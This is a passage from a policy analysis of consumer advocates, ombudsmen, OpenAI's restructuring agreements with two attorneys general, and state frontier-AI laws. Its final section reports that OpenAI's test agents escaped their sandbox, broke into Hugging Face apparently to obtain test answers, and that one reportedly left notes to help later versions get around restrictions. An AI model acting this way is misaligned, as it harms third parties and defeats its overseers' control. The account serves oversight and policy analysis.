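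In states with an advocate, commissions allowed a return about 0.45 percentage points lower. For the average company in 2007, this meant $7.9 million a year less in income, or $6.12 off a household's annual bill. A typical advocate's office cost $1 million to $2 million a year in 2009, so the reduction at a single average company was several times the cost of the office. Companies in states with an advocate were also 14 percentage points less likely to go through a review in any given year. The researchers think companies expected a fight, so they controlled their costs better or put off asking for more.

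They found a larger effect, about $42 a year per household, from commissions charging homes less and businesses more. That moves money between customers without taking any from the company. The estimate is also shaky because it rests on only three states that created advocates between 1990 and 2007. An earlier paper on reviews from the 1980s, Holburn and Spiller's *Interest Group Representation in Administrative Institutions* (2002), linked advocates to lower prices for industry instead.

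The main difficulty is that states choose whether to have an advocate. *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* (Holburn and Vanden Bergh, 2006) found that a state's politics affected this choice more than fuel costs did. Comparing a state before and after it creates an advocate removes the effect of permanent differences between states, such as a long tradition of consumer protection, but not of other changes made at the same time. A new government that creates an advocate may also appoint tougher commissioners, and the advocate would then get the credit for their decisions. Of the 16 states that created an advocate after 1980, 12 did so between 1981 and 1984, so the result depends heavily on one short period.

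Fremeth and colleagues tried to get around this by using the presence of a state ombudsman to predict which states would have an advocate. State ombudsmen take no part in price cases, so in principle they can be linked to prices only through the advocate. This method gave a larger effect, 0.83 points. But the researchers expected the two offices to go together because states with ombudsmen may have more pro-consumer politics, which could lower prices even without an advocate. Advocates probably reduce what companies earn, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

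### What settlements achieved in Florida

Most of the money that Florida's Public Counsel won came from settlements. Littlechild examined 233 decisions from 1976 to 2002 on the revenues of electricity, gas and telephone companies, almost all made while Jack Shreve was Public Counsel.

| | Public Counsel signed a settlement | No such settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of company profits | 29 cases | 64 cases |
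| Average cut in the company's revenue | $49.6 million | $6.7 million |
| Company requests for higher prices | 6 cases | 76 cases |
| Average share of the request granted | 34.7% | 52.2% |

The 29 settlements made up 77% of the total value of the cuts. However, Public Counsel had good reason to save its effort for the biggest cases, which would have produced larger cuts under any procedure. In 1988 it failed to reach a settlement with Southern Bell, a telephone company, and the commission then ordered cuts that Littlechild values at more than $290 million, far more than the average settlement. The table therefore reflects where the office put its effort, and can't be used to work out how much customers would have got without the office.

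In *The bird in hand*, Littlechild (2009) makes a stronger claim about electricity alone, that settlements gave customers more than $3 billion in reductions that were larger or earlier than the commission would have ordered. In return, the companies got more flexible accounting. *A study of the negotiated-settlement practice in regulation* estimates that in Florida's negotiations both the advocate and the company cared more about the immediate price change than about later prices and revenue. This is a reason for caution, because an advocate can announce a price cut today and customers may not notice if they pay for it later.

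Because the negotiations are confidential, the public can't see what each side gave up. Other consumer groups sometimes object to the result. In 2013, several urged the commission to delay a settlement that Public Counsel had signed with Duke Energy over two nuclear projects (WFSU, 2013). One had closed and the other was never built, but customers were still paying for both.

### Who pays for data centres' electricity?

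AI has created a new kind of dispute for these advocates. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city, so the power company may have to build lines and power stations for it years in advance. If the company spends $400 million and the data centre closes after paying back $100 million, other customers may have to cover the remaining $300 million.

In 2024, AEP Ohio, a power company that serves the Columbus area, proposed that data centres commit to paying for the power they reserve. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, signed a settlement supporting a version of the plan, while Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft backed a rival settlement. In July 2025, the state's utility commission sided with AEP Ohio and the advocate. For up to 12 years, large new data centres must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Data centres' requests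 for power from AEP Ohio then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many had been speculative. The power company also wanted these terms, so it's hard to say how much difference the advocate made.

Indiana's advocate signed a settlement with Indiana Michigan Power, a local campaign group, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the commission approved it in February 2025. The settlement requires very large new customers to sign contracts of at least 12 years and pay for at least 80% of the capacity they reserve.

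In August 2025, Florida Power & Light settled with a group made up mostly of large business customers, and in November the commission approved the deal over the objection of Florida's Public Counsel. The deal raises about $6.9 billion over four years. It also cut the share of reserved power that the largest data centres must pay for to 70%, from the 90% the company had first proposed. Public Counsel had also objected to the company's 2012 deal with its biggest customers, arguing that it moved $50 million of costs onto households and small businesses, as Utility Dive reported. The Florida Supreme Court later ruled that the commission could approve a settlement that Public Counsel had not signed. The office could therefore argue its case, but it could not block a deal between the company and better-organised customers.

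### Weaker seats in insurance

Insurance regulators have tried several ways to hear from consumers. *Preventing capture through consumer empowerment programs* (Schwarcz, 2013) divides these into government advocates and schemes that support private groups, either by giving them a seat on a panel or by paying their costs. Texas has a government advocate, the Office of Public Insurance Counsel, which can join hearings on insurance prices as a party. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators write model rules, appoints consumer representatives who can speak at its meetings but cannot demand an insurer's files or appeal a decision.

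According to the editors' summary in *The Possibility of Preventing Capture* (2013), Schwarcz saw considerable potential in several of these schemes and thought that combining the two most successful kinds could work especially well. His study compares institutions and does not estimate what consumers saved. He was also one of the association's funded representatives, which gave him unusual access and perhaps a stake in its conclusions.

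The representatives' own accounts are less hopeful. According to Birny Birnbaum, another representative, in PropertyCasualty360 (2009), the association's 2009 budget for consumer participation was $120,000, less than the salary of one industry lobbyist. Schwarcz noted that most representatives had other jobs and little time to press their views between meetings. By 2023 there were 41 representatives, 24 of them funded. But when Birnbaum announced his retirement from the role, he told InsuranceNewsNet in *Longtime consumer advocate Birny Birnbaum to retire from NAIC duties* that regulators "sort of listen" and that the industry "just has a lot more influence".

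### The federal advocate that Congress rejected

In the 1960s and 1970s, Congress considered creating an advocate for consumers across all industries. Senator Estes Kefauver proposed a Department of Consumers in 1961. From 1970 on, bills for an independent agency passed the House or the Senate several times, but none became law. The 1975 version would have created an Agency for Consumer Advocacy to argue for consumers before federal agencies and courts. The bill's sponsors gave assurances that the agency would have no legal power to make businesses change their practices, according to a White House memo (Kendall, 1975, in *S. 200, The Senate Consumer Protection Act of 1975*).

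President Carter supported the idea, and the campaigner Ralph Nader led a coalition of 95 groups behind it. In September 1977, The Harvard Crimson reported that supporters had expected an easy win until the US Chamber of Commerce led a huge lobbying effort against the bill. By February 1978, supporters were calling the proposed body the Office of Consumer Representation. The House rejected the bill on 8 February by 227 votes to 189.

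Opponents argued that the proposed consumer agency would duplicate the work of existing agencies. In a 1978 statement from his office, Nick Rahall, a Democratic congressman from West Virginia, said that taxpayers should not pay for "another bureaucracy" to do what agencies ought to be doing already. He put the cost at $32 million, or about 15 cents for each American. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, by contrast warned that an earlier bill would create a "super agency" that could intervene in any regulatory procedure and fund activist groups. Some members of Congress wanted something narrower. Voteview, a database of congressional votes, lists an amendment that would have put a separate consumer counsel in each of 23 departments.

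The breadth of the mandate was a weakness. A utility advocate can assume that most customers want lower bills, but an advocate for all consumers would have had to choose between those who wanted cheaper cars and those who wanted safer ones. Nader, in *Post Mortem on the Consumer Agency's Defeat*, blamed campaign money, and wrote that members had told him they liked the bill but could not afford to lose business donors. Business was not united against the bill, though. Carter, in *Consumer Agency Legislation*, mentioned more than 100 companies, including Montgomery Ward and Mobil, in arguing for it. The two explanations are compatible, since Olson's collective action problem affects voters as well as litigants.

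Congress and the agencies created some narrower advocates, but these did not last. From 1974, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated air fares, let its own Office of the Consumer Advocate argue before it. The office also handled passengers' complaints about lost bags and overbooked flights, which Stein believes kept it in touch with the people it represented. When Congress deregulated the airlines, it abolished the board and the office with it.

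### How an ombudsman works

An ombudsman starts with one person's complaint. In the traditional model, as Stein describes it, the ombudsman can publicly criticise a government body but cannot overturn its decision. Iowa's state ombudsman, created in 1972, works this way. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints about banks, insurers and lenders, can also make a company pay compensation.

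| | Iowa's ombudsman | UK Financial Ombudsman Service |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about | State and local government | Financial companies |
| Outcome | Recommendation, sometimes public criticism | Decision that binds the company if the complainant accepts it |
| If the other side refuses | Pressure from the press and legislators | Complainant can enforce the award in court |
| Who pays | The state | The companies, through a levy and case fees |

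A British customer first complains to the bank, which normally has eight weeks to reply. A customer who is still unhappy has six months to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free and requires no lawyer. An investigator asks both sides for evidence and suggests an outcome, and most cases end there. Either side can ask an ombudsman for a final decision on what is "fair and reasonable", and the ombudsman can take into account a bank's failure to supply information. If the customer accepts the decision, the bank must pay, up to a limit of £445,000 for recent events as of 2025. A customer who rejects it can still sue.

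Banks pay the Financial Ombudsman Service a fee for most cases it receives, so refusing small but valid claims is expensive. This mattered after banks sold payment protection insurance to millions of borrowers, many of whom didn't need it or could never have claimed on it. The service took about two million complaints, the financial regulator set rules for compensation, and in 2011 the High Court rejected the banks' challenge. Companies eventually repaid more than £38 billion. Much of this was due to the regulator's rules and the court's ruling, but people also had reason to claim a few hundred or a few thousand pounds because complaining was free and the result was binding.

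Companies have long complained that thousands of individual rulings by Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service add up to rules that no regulator made. In July 2025, the British government announced plans to limit the service's discretion. Ombudsmen who can only make recommendations attract less of this criticism because governments can ignore them.

### Ombudsman staff examine an algorithm

In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues at TU Delft tested how much an ombudsman or a campaign group could do with published information about an algorithm. They worked with four staff from a Dutch city, two from a municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil-society organisations. The city publishes a register of its algorithms, with 18 in use. The researchers chose Avola, which applies the written rules on welfare benefits and advises caseworkers on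 who qualifies.

Researchers mapped the system from the register and other public documents. In three-hour workshops, participants marked what was missing and what they could not explain. The researchers combined the maps and used a method from industrial safety engineering to trace how the system could wrongly deny someone benefits and why nobody might catch the mistake.

The register confirmed that the city had assessed the risks to privacy and fundamental rights, but gave no results. The city let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment, which external observers would have had to request under freedom of information law. The assessment mentioned legal tests without describing them, and instead of giving an error rate it stated that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached". Officials in a Dutch city must cooperate with its ombudsman, but in this case cooperation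 would have produced a document without these details. The researchers also worried that the city might handle complaints one by one and so miss a pattern.

Of the two groups of outsiders, the civil-society staff asked what type of algorithm it was, who had assessed it and whether the assessment covered the current version. The ombudsman staff cared more about what happened to the citizen and added the least to the maps. One of them said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". An ombudsman who hears a complaint about software may therefore need outside technical help even when the records are good.

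The study covered only eight participants, one city and one tool, so it can't show how often such scrutiny fails. The failures it describes are hypothetical, and the researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights. But Avola follows written rules, and its owner cooperated voluntarily. A frontier model learns its behaviour from data, so an outsider would find it much harder to check, especially if the developer resisted.

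### Which conditions hold for AI developers?

Utility advocates depend on rate cases, which companies can't avoid. An electricity company needs the commission's permission to raise its rates, so it has to submit evidence and answer questions. In the United States, a frontier developer generally needs no regulator's permission to release a model or raise the price of a subscription. An advocate for AI users would have no case to join unless a legislature created one, for example by requiring a hearing before the release of any model above a certain level of risk.

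The experts in a price case also share a method, using market data from similar companies to argue about the right return. If the commission gets it wrong by half a point, it can correct the mistake at the next review, on average 3.6 years later. There is no accepted way to turn an AI model's test results into a probability of serious harm, and some harms would need action before the next review.

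Monopoly itself seems less important. British banks compete, yet they must accept the Financial Ombudsman Service's decisions because they need authorisation to do business. A law could impose the same condition on companies that sell AI services. There are proposals for both an AI ombudsman and an AI consumer advocate. An ombudsman would suit a subscriber with a wrong bill or a locked account. The nurse whose details leaked through her nephew's assistant could complain only if the rules covered people who had never been customers. The British rules have moved in that direction. Since 2019, people tricked by a fraudster into making a payment have been able to complain about the bank that received the money, as well as their own. A change like this would not help people at risk from an accident that has not happened yet.

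Some of these conditions hold for frontier AI. There are only a few frontier developers, so one office could face the same companies for decades, as Florida's Public Counsel did. They are also large enough to pay a levy. Advocates already deal with developers that build data centres when electricity prices are at issue. Ohio's advocate could challenge evidence from Google and Meta about how much power they should have to pay for, but it has no similar forum for questioning them about what their models do.

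## What did two attorneys general obtain when OpenAI restructured?

Delaware and California have had a forum for questioning a frontier developer about its models because OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware and based in San Francisco. When OpenAI wanted to become more like an ordinary company, it had to satisfy both states' attorneys general, who supervise charities. In October 2025 they let the restructuring go ahead in return for about 20 commitments.

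### Why charity law gave the states leverage

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California law makes its attorney general primarily responsible for supervising charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business there. Both officials could act without a victim or a financial loss.

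Either attorney general could have asked a judge to block the restructuring, arguing that it would divert charitable assets from their purpose or that the directors had breached their duties. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit would have taken time, and the Los Angeles Times reported that SoftBank, the lead investor in a $40 billion funding round, could reduce its investment if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. Suing also carried a risk for California, because OpenAI executives had reportedly raised the possibility of leaving the state, although Sam Altman, the chief executive, later said he had told Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, that the company would not threaten to leave if the state sued.

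OpenAI's first plan, announced in December 2024, would have transferred the business to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a public goal against shareholders' returns. The nonprofit would have kept shares but lost control, and would have run charitable projects in areas such as health care and education. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024. She hired a New York law firm and the investment bank Moelis for it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025). Her spokesman told the newspaper that the state rarely intervenes at this level, and usually does so in cases involving nonprofit hospitals.

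In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Jennings's office credited "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general for the decision, and OpenAI wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that it had made several changes as a result of its talks with them. OpenAI was less conciliatory towards the nonprofits and unions that had petitioned Bonta to step in. Its lawyers told him in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition "advances serious misconceptions".

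The review also gave the two officials influence over the product. In September 2025 they wrote to OpenAI about their "serious concerns" over ChatGPT's safety, especially for children and teenagers, as reported in WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. Unlike other attorneys general, who could also have sent such a letter, these two could go to court over a deal that the company badly needed.

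### What the California memorandum requires

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Department of Justice, 2025) on 27 October 2025, the day before the restructuring took effect. The clauses below matter most for safety and supervision.

| Clause | Commitment | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission | No full definition of "safety and security" |
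| 9, 11 | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has an approval right over safety matters and can halt a release | The documents that set out its powers are not public |
| 14 | Within a year, a second director sits only on the nonprofit's board | All the others may sit on both boards |
| 17 | The company reports publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | No required contents and no date for the first report |
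| 18 | Senior executives are available to meet the state every quarter, and a committee of nonprofit directors twice a year | The meetings are private |
| 19 | The state gets 21 days' written notice before a change of control, a change of mission, a cut in the nonprofit's rights or a move of headquarters out of California | The state gets a warning but no veto |
| 20 | The state may hire experts at the nonprofit's expense | Only to review the changes in clause 19 |
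| 24 | The San Francisco Superior Court decides disputes | Only the state and OpenAI are parties |

Clause 8 goes further than ordinary company law. Suppose a model is ready for release, but its testers want another month to study a worrying result, and the delay would cost $500 million in sales. The directors of a normal public benefit corporation could weigh the lost sales against the risk, but OpenAI's directors have to ignore the lost sales. The rule is hard to enforce, though, because a director who believes humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of its rivals can still vote to release the model now and honestly call that a decision about the mission.

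OpenAI's earlier mission statement included the word "safely", but the current one, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, does not. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit management, told Fortune (2026) that "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable" for safety, which neither board's mission mentions. Jennings's office described the mission as including safe development, and clause 4 requires the company to publish the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, one of which is long-term safety. A judge could draw on both, but would still have to read safety into a mission statement that doesn't mention it.

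The committee in clauses 9 to 11 can stop a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair must be a director of the nonprofit but not of the company, and may attend all the company's board meetings as an observer. The committee is stronger than it was when OpenAI (2024) announced it, with Altman as a member and the task of making recommendations to the board. Clause 11 expressly mentions halting a release, but the committee's power over models that the company is still training or testing rests on more general wording about overseeing "model development" and requiring "mitigation measures".

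Clause 20 lets the state charge the nonprofit for experts when OpenAI proposes a corporate change, such as a change to its mission. The state can't use the clause to pay an engineer to examine a model or investigate an accident, so it is much narrower than the budget that lets a utility advocate hire its own expert. Clause 19 also covers only corporate events, so OpenAI can release its most dangerous model yet without telling the attorney general in advance.

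California relied on what OpenAI had told it when it agreed not to object to the restructuring. Clause 22 makes that promise conditional on OpenAI having omitted no material facts, and in clause 28 the state says it is relying solely on the company's information and "waives none" of its rights. The state can object again if OpenAI misled it. But it would first have to discover the omission, and the memorandum gives it no power to inspect files or interview staff, though it can issue subpoenas under other laws.

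The memorandum also has no schedule of penalties. It is enforceable, unlike the White House pledge, but weaker than a court-approved settlement, because the state would have to start a new case and prove the breach before any court would order OpenAI to do anything.

### How Delaware's terms differ

Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection" on 28 October. Its terms are nearly the same as California's, including the committee, the 21 days' notice and the experts. The main difference is that California also obtained promises to keep the headquarters and charitable assets in the state. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the commitment to stay among the office's main achievements. Six of the nine opening recitals in California's memorandum concern jobs, taxes and other ties between OpenAI and the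 state, and none mentions safety. Jobs in San Francisco are a legitimate concern for a Californian official, but most of the charity's beneficiaries live elsewhere and gained nothing from the commitment to stay.

### Better than the plan, worse than before

The table draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which compares the result with OpenAI's first plan and its old structure. Not For Private Gain is a coalition of former OpenAI staff and legal advocates that had urged both states to block the restructuring.

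| | Before | First plan, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole business | None | Approval on safety, and the power to appoint company directors |
| Oversight by attorneys general | Yes, through the nonprofit | None over the business | Yes, over the nonprofit's powers and the agreed terms |
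| Nonprofit's share | About 2%, plus all profits above a cap | A reported $30 billion, no profits above the cap | 26%, worth about $130 billion, no profits above the cap |

The attorneys general obtained much more than the first plan offered, but the public still lost compared with the old structure, at least on paper. The nonprofit's power to appoint company directors also matters less than it seems. At the time of the deal, every nonprofit director except the committee's chair also sat on the company's board, so these directors were in effect appointing themselves. Other shareholders can remove a company director by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

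Whether the nonprofit gains financially from the new terms depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Investors' profits used to be capped, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI has not published the details of the cap, so suppose it would have let investors take $1 trillion in total. If the company eventually paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the old rule, but its 26% share would now give it $1.3 trillion. If the company paid out only $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received almost nothing under the old rule and would now receive $130 billion. On these figures, the new terms are better for the nonprofit if the total payout is below about $1.35 trillion and worse if it is higher. The nonprofit also holds a warrant, a right to more shares if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private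 Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed over caution.

Public Citizen had urged both attorneys general to reject an earlier version of this deal, which included a stake worth $100 billion. In May 2026, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta to reopen the agreed terms. The memorandum can end only if both sides agree in writing, so the coalition's best legal route is probably clause 22, which would require evidence that OpenAI had withheld something material. The state would have to make that argument, because the coalition is not a party to the memorandum.

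### Has OpenAI kept its commitments?

The best evidence that the committee does anything comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, he testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for more data had held up releases on many other occasions, and that the company had never pushed back. But he didn't say publicly which models these were or why the committee intervened. The committee is older than the October 2025 agreement, so the delays may have come before it, in which case they would be weak evidence of what the states achieved.

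Not For Private Gain (2026) quoted this testimony in a review of the agreement in early September 2026. Its signatories are hardly neutral, since they include Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed, but they gave a verdict and a reason for each of 20 commitments. They rated five as met and presumed that OpenAI was meeting another eight, mostly because there was no public sign of a breach. They listed three as possible breaches and one as partly met, and said it was too early or too uncertain to judge the other three. Nearly all the evidence of whether OpenAI follows the public memorandum is private, and even this motivated and well-informed group could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the commitments.

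One of the possible breaches concerned staff. Clause 13 obliges the company to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. The reviewers found no public evidence that anyone worked full time on overseeing the company. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires in March 2026, for grant-making and general operations, and had no chief executive. At the Musk trial Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said it was the company that "ensures safety". The company does do the research, but the agreement also requires the nonprofit to check it, which a few part-time directors would struggle to do without help.

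Clause 8 may also have been breached. The reviewers pointed to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and asked whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes. OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident. The reviewers credited OpenAI for pausing much of the training and testing of its Astra model that August, when it judged that the model might have critical hacking abilities. An accident doesn't prove that directors put profit first, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether they did without the committee's records.

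The third concerned independence. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but clause 15 lets the company's board decide who qualifies. By the reviewers' count, six of the nonprofit's ten directors have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including the heads of two banks that are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical review, reports that Altman holds more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

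The commitment to a second nonprofit-only director had a firm deadline of late October 2026. The September review found that OpenAI had not named one and had added two directors in July who sat on both boards. On 9 September OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who led its research on aligning AI with human interests from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government on testing frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, announced that he would be only a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, which would not have met the commitment. The Foundation also put him on the safety committee.

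Christiano's appointment came about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* calls it the bare minimum, since nine of the 11 directors still sit on both boards. In clause 14, OpenAI promised that "at least one current NFP director" would serve only on the nonprofit's board, but Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed. A strict reading would have required an existing director to leave the company's board. Under Delaware's summary, OpenAI needs only two nonprofit directors who are not on the company's board, which it now has. The Foundation said that the appointment built on its commitments to the two states, and that people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions" strengthen its governance. Christiano has the expertise critics had asked for, so on this point the agreement seems to have produced more than its minimum.

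OpenAI had not published the annual report by early September 2026 and does not seem to have done so by early December, more than 13 months after the restructuring. Critics had expected it by the anniversary. Clause 17 requires a report "at least annually" but sets no date for the first one, so OpenAI could argue that it still has time. The natural reading, though, is that the first report was due within a year, which would make it late. This is the only commitment that anyone can check online.

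### Supervision by agreement

The agreement came quickly compared with litigation. Jennings finished her review in just over a year, while Musk's lawsuit, filed two months before she began, did not reach a verdict until May 2026. The agreement was also more detailed than a judge's order would likely have been. A court might have blocked or allowed the restructuring, but it would hardly have required the company to let a committee chair observe its board meetings.

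The drawback was that the attorneys general settled the terms on the public's behalf in private. Campaigners could write letters, but they had no draft to comment on. They also had no right to question OpenAI's experts, unlike a consumer advocate in an electricity case. The states then published the result without the board resolution and the contract that define the committee's powers. Not For Private Gain has been asking for the resolution since November 2025.

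The agreement also did not reliably give California information. Clause 18 promises the state "timely information" about OpenAI's operations, but Bonta's office had to subpoena the company after the Hugging Face incident, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports the state's complaint that it received "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively and had published detailed reports. The state's lawsuit over the incident names both the nonprofit and the company as defendants, but the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*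 relies on other laws instead of the memorandum.

The states' bargaining power was greatest before the restructuring, when OpenAI needed them not to sue. They may have similar power again if OpenAI sells shares to the public, which its finance chief has said will happen in 2027 or sooner. If the sale required a change to the nonprofit's special voting shares, clause 19 would give the states 21 days to decide whether to fight it.

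No other leading developer has given a state a similar opportunity to intervene. Anthropic began as a public benefit corporation, and Google and Meta are conventional companies, so the attorney general has no charity to protect. Nor can the attorney general enforce Anthropic's mission, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose.

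## How are American states taking AI developers to court?

When there is no charity to supervise, a state has to sue an AI developer under its general laws on business, accidents and nuisances, or under a statute written for frontier developers. California, New York and Illinois have passed such statutes since September 2025, but the lawsuits of 2026 rest mainly on the older laws.

### The older laws

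California's main consumer-protection statute, the Unfair Competition Law, covers practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The state can prove fraud by showing that a company's statements were likely to deceive the public, without finding anyone who believed them. A breach of another law, such as a privacy statute, counts as an unlawful practice and so also violates the Unfair Competition Law.

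Public nuisance began as a way to deal with blocked roads and foul rivers. A California court asks whether an interference is substantial and whether it is unreasonable, which means weighing the harm against the usefulness of whatever causes it. A danger can be enough to count as a public nuisance. In *R v Lister* (1857), an English court upheld a conviction for storing large amounts of a flammable liquid in a London warehouse close to people's homes.

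American courts disagree about how far nuisance law applies to modern industry. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court held that paint companies had created a nuisance by promoting lead paint for homes when they knew it was poisonous. The case began in 2000 and ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. In 2021, the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson and refused to apply nuisance law to the sale of a legal product.

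Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective design or a missing warning, even if it took reasonable care. It requires a product, a defect and an injured person, and judges have only begun to decide whether a chatbot counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue such claims over the design of Character.AI, which her 14-year-old son had used before his suicide. Product liability doesn't suit a model that a developer is still testing in-house, because no customer has used it.

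### Three frontier laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and the other two laws follow its design. It applies to general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Because the threshold measures computing power rather than ability, a developer that trains an equally dangerous model with fewer operations than the threshold has no duties under the law for that model.

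A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it identifies and limits catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of a few listed ways. These include a cyberattack without human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The framework must also cover models used only internally, and the developer normally sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of those internal risks every three months. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

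New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed a good deal from California's SB 53, but an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it into line, according to the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* followed in July. It copies California's main definitions and adds a compulsory audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The table's information on New York comes from CIO Dive and LexisNexis' *NY's New AI Safety Bill & More* (2025).

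| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 in part; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new model; make no misleading safety statements | Much the same as California's | The same, plus a yearly independent audit |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | 72 hours, to the state | 72 hours, to the emergency management agency and the attorney general |
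| Enforcement | Attorney general only; up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Attorney general only, through civil proceedings |

Lawyers disagree about when incident reporting starts in Illinois. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, says most of the Act takes effect in January 2027, while The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) gives January 2028.

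The definition of an incident probably matters more than the reporting deadline. California and Illinois require a report in four situations. The first two involve death or bodily injury, either after a loss of control or after tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). The third is actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that escapes and breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone may not fit any of the four.

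The public sees little of what developers report, because SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. Anyone can report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office must review only developers' reports. It may pass those to the state attorney general. In Illinois, the attorney general receives developers' reports directly.

The Illinois auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and may read unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to do so on its premises and without making copies. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, chiefly by publishing a framework and following it, so a company could pass by following a weak framework.

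Besides the attorney general, only employees can sue under SB 53, and only if their company punished them for reporting a danger or tried to stop them from reporting it. A campaign group that thinks a developer has broken its own framework can only ask the attorney general to act, as the Midas Project did over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its most advanced models, and on a more capable unreleased model, without the safeguards that block dangerous hacking in its public products. They were not supposed to have internet access, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test.

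The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), relying on press reports and Hugging Face's own technical account, counted more than 17,000 hostile actions by the agents. It also said that OpenAI learned it was responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) gives California's later figures of about 700 agents and two and a half days. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July and has said that the break-in did not affect customer data or its services.

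The Iowa office's account comes from a letter that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, and 14 others, all Republicans, sent to Sam Altman on 3 August. They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, including anything about earlier intrusions by its models, staff complaints about safeguards, and notes that one agent reportedly left to help later versions of itself get around OpenAI's restrictions. They also demanded protection for whistleblowers and a halt to internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking.

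A letter like this can't force a company to hand anything over. But American courts expect a company to keep relevant evidence once it can foresee a lawsuit, and they can impose sanctions if it doesn't. After 3 August, OpenAI could hardly claim that it hadn't foreseen one. The demand to stop the tests was riskier, because a developer that doesn't measure a model's hacking ability may unknowingly release a dangerous model. The attorneys general partly allowed for this by asking for a halt only until OpenAI could show it had such tests under control.

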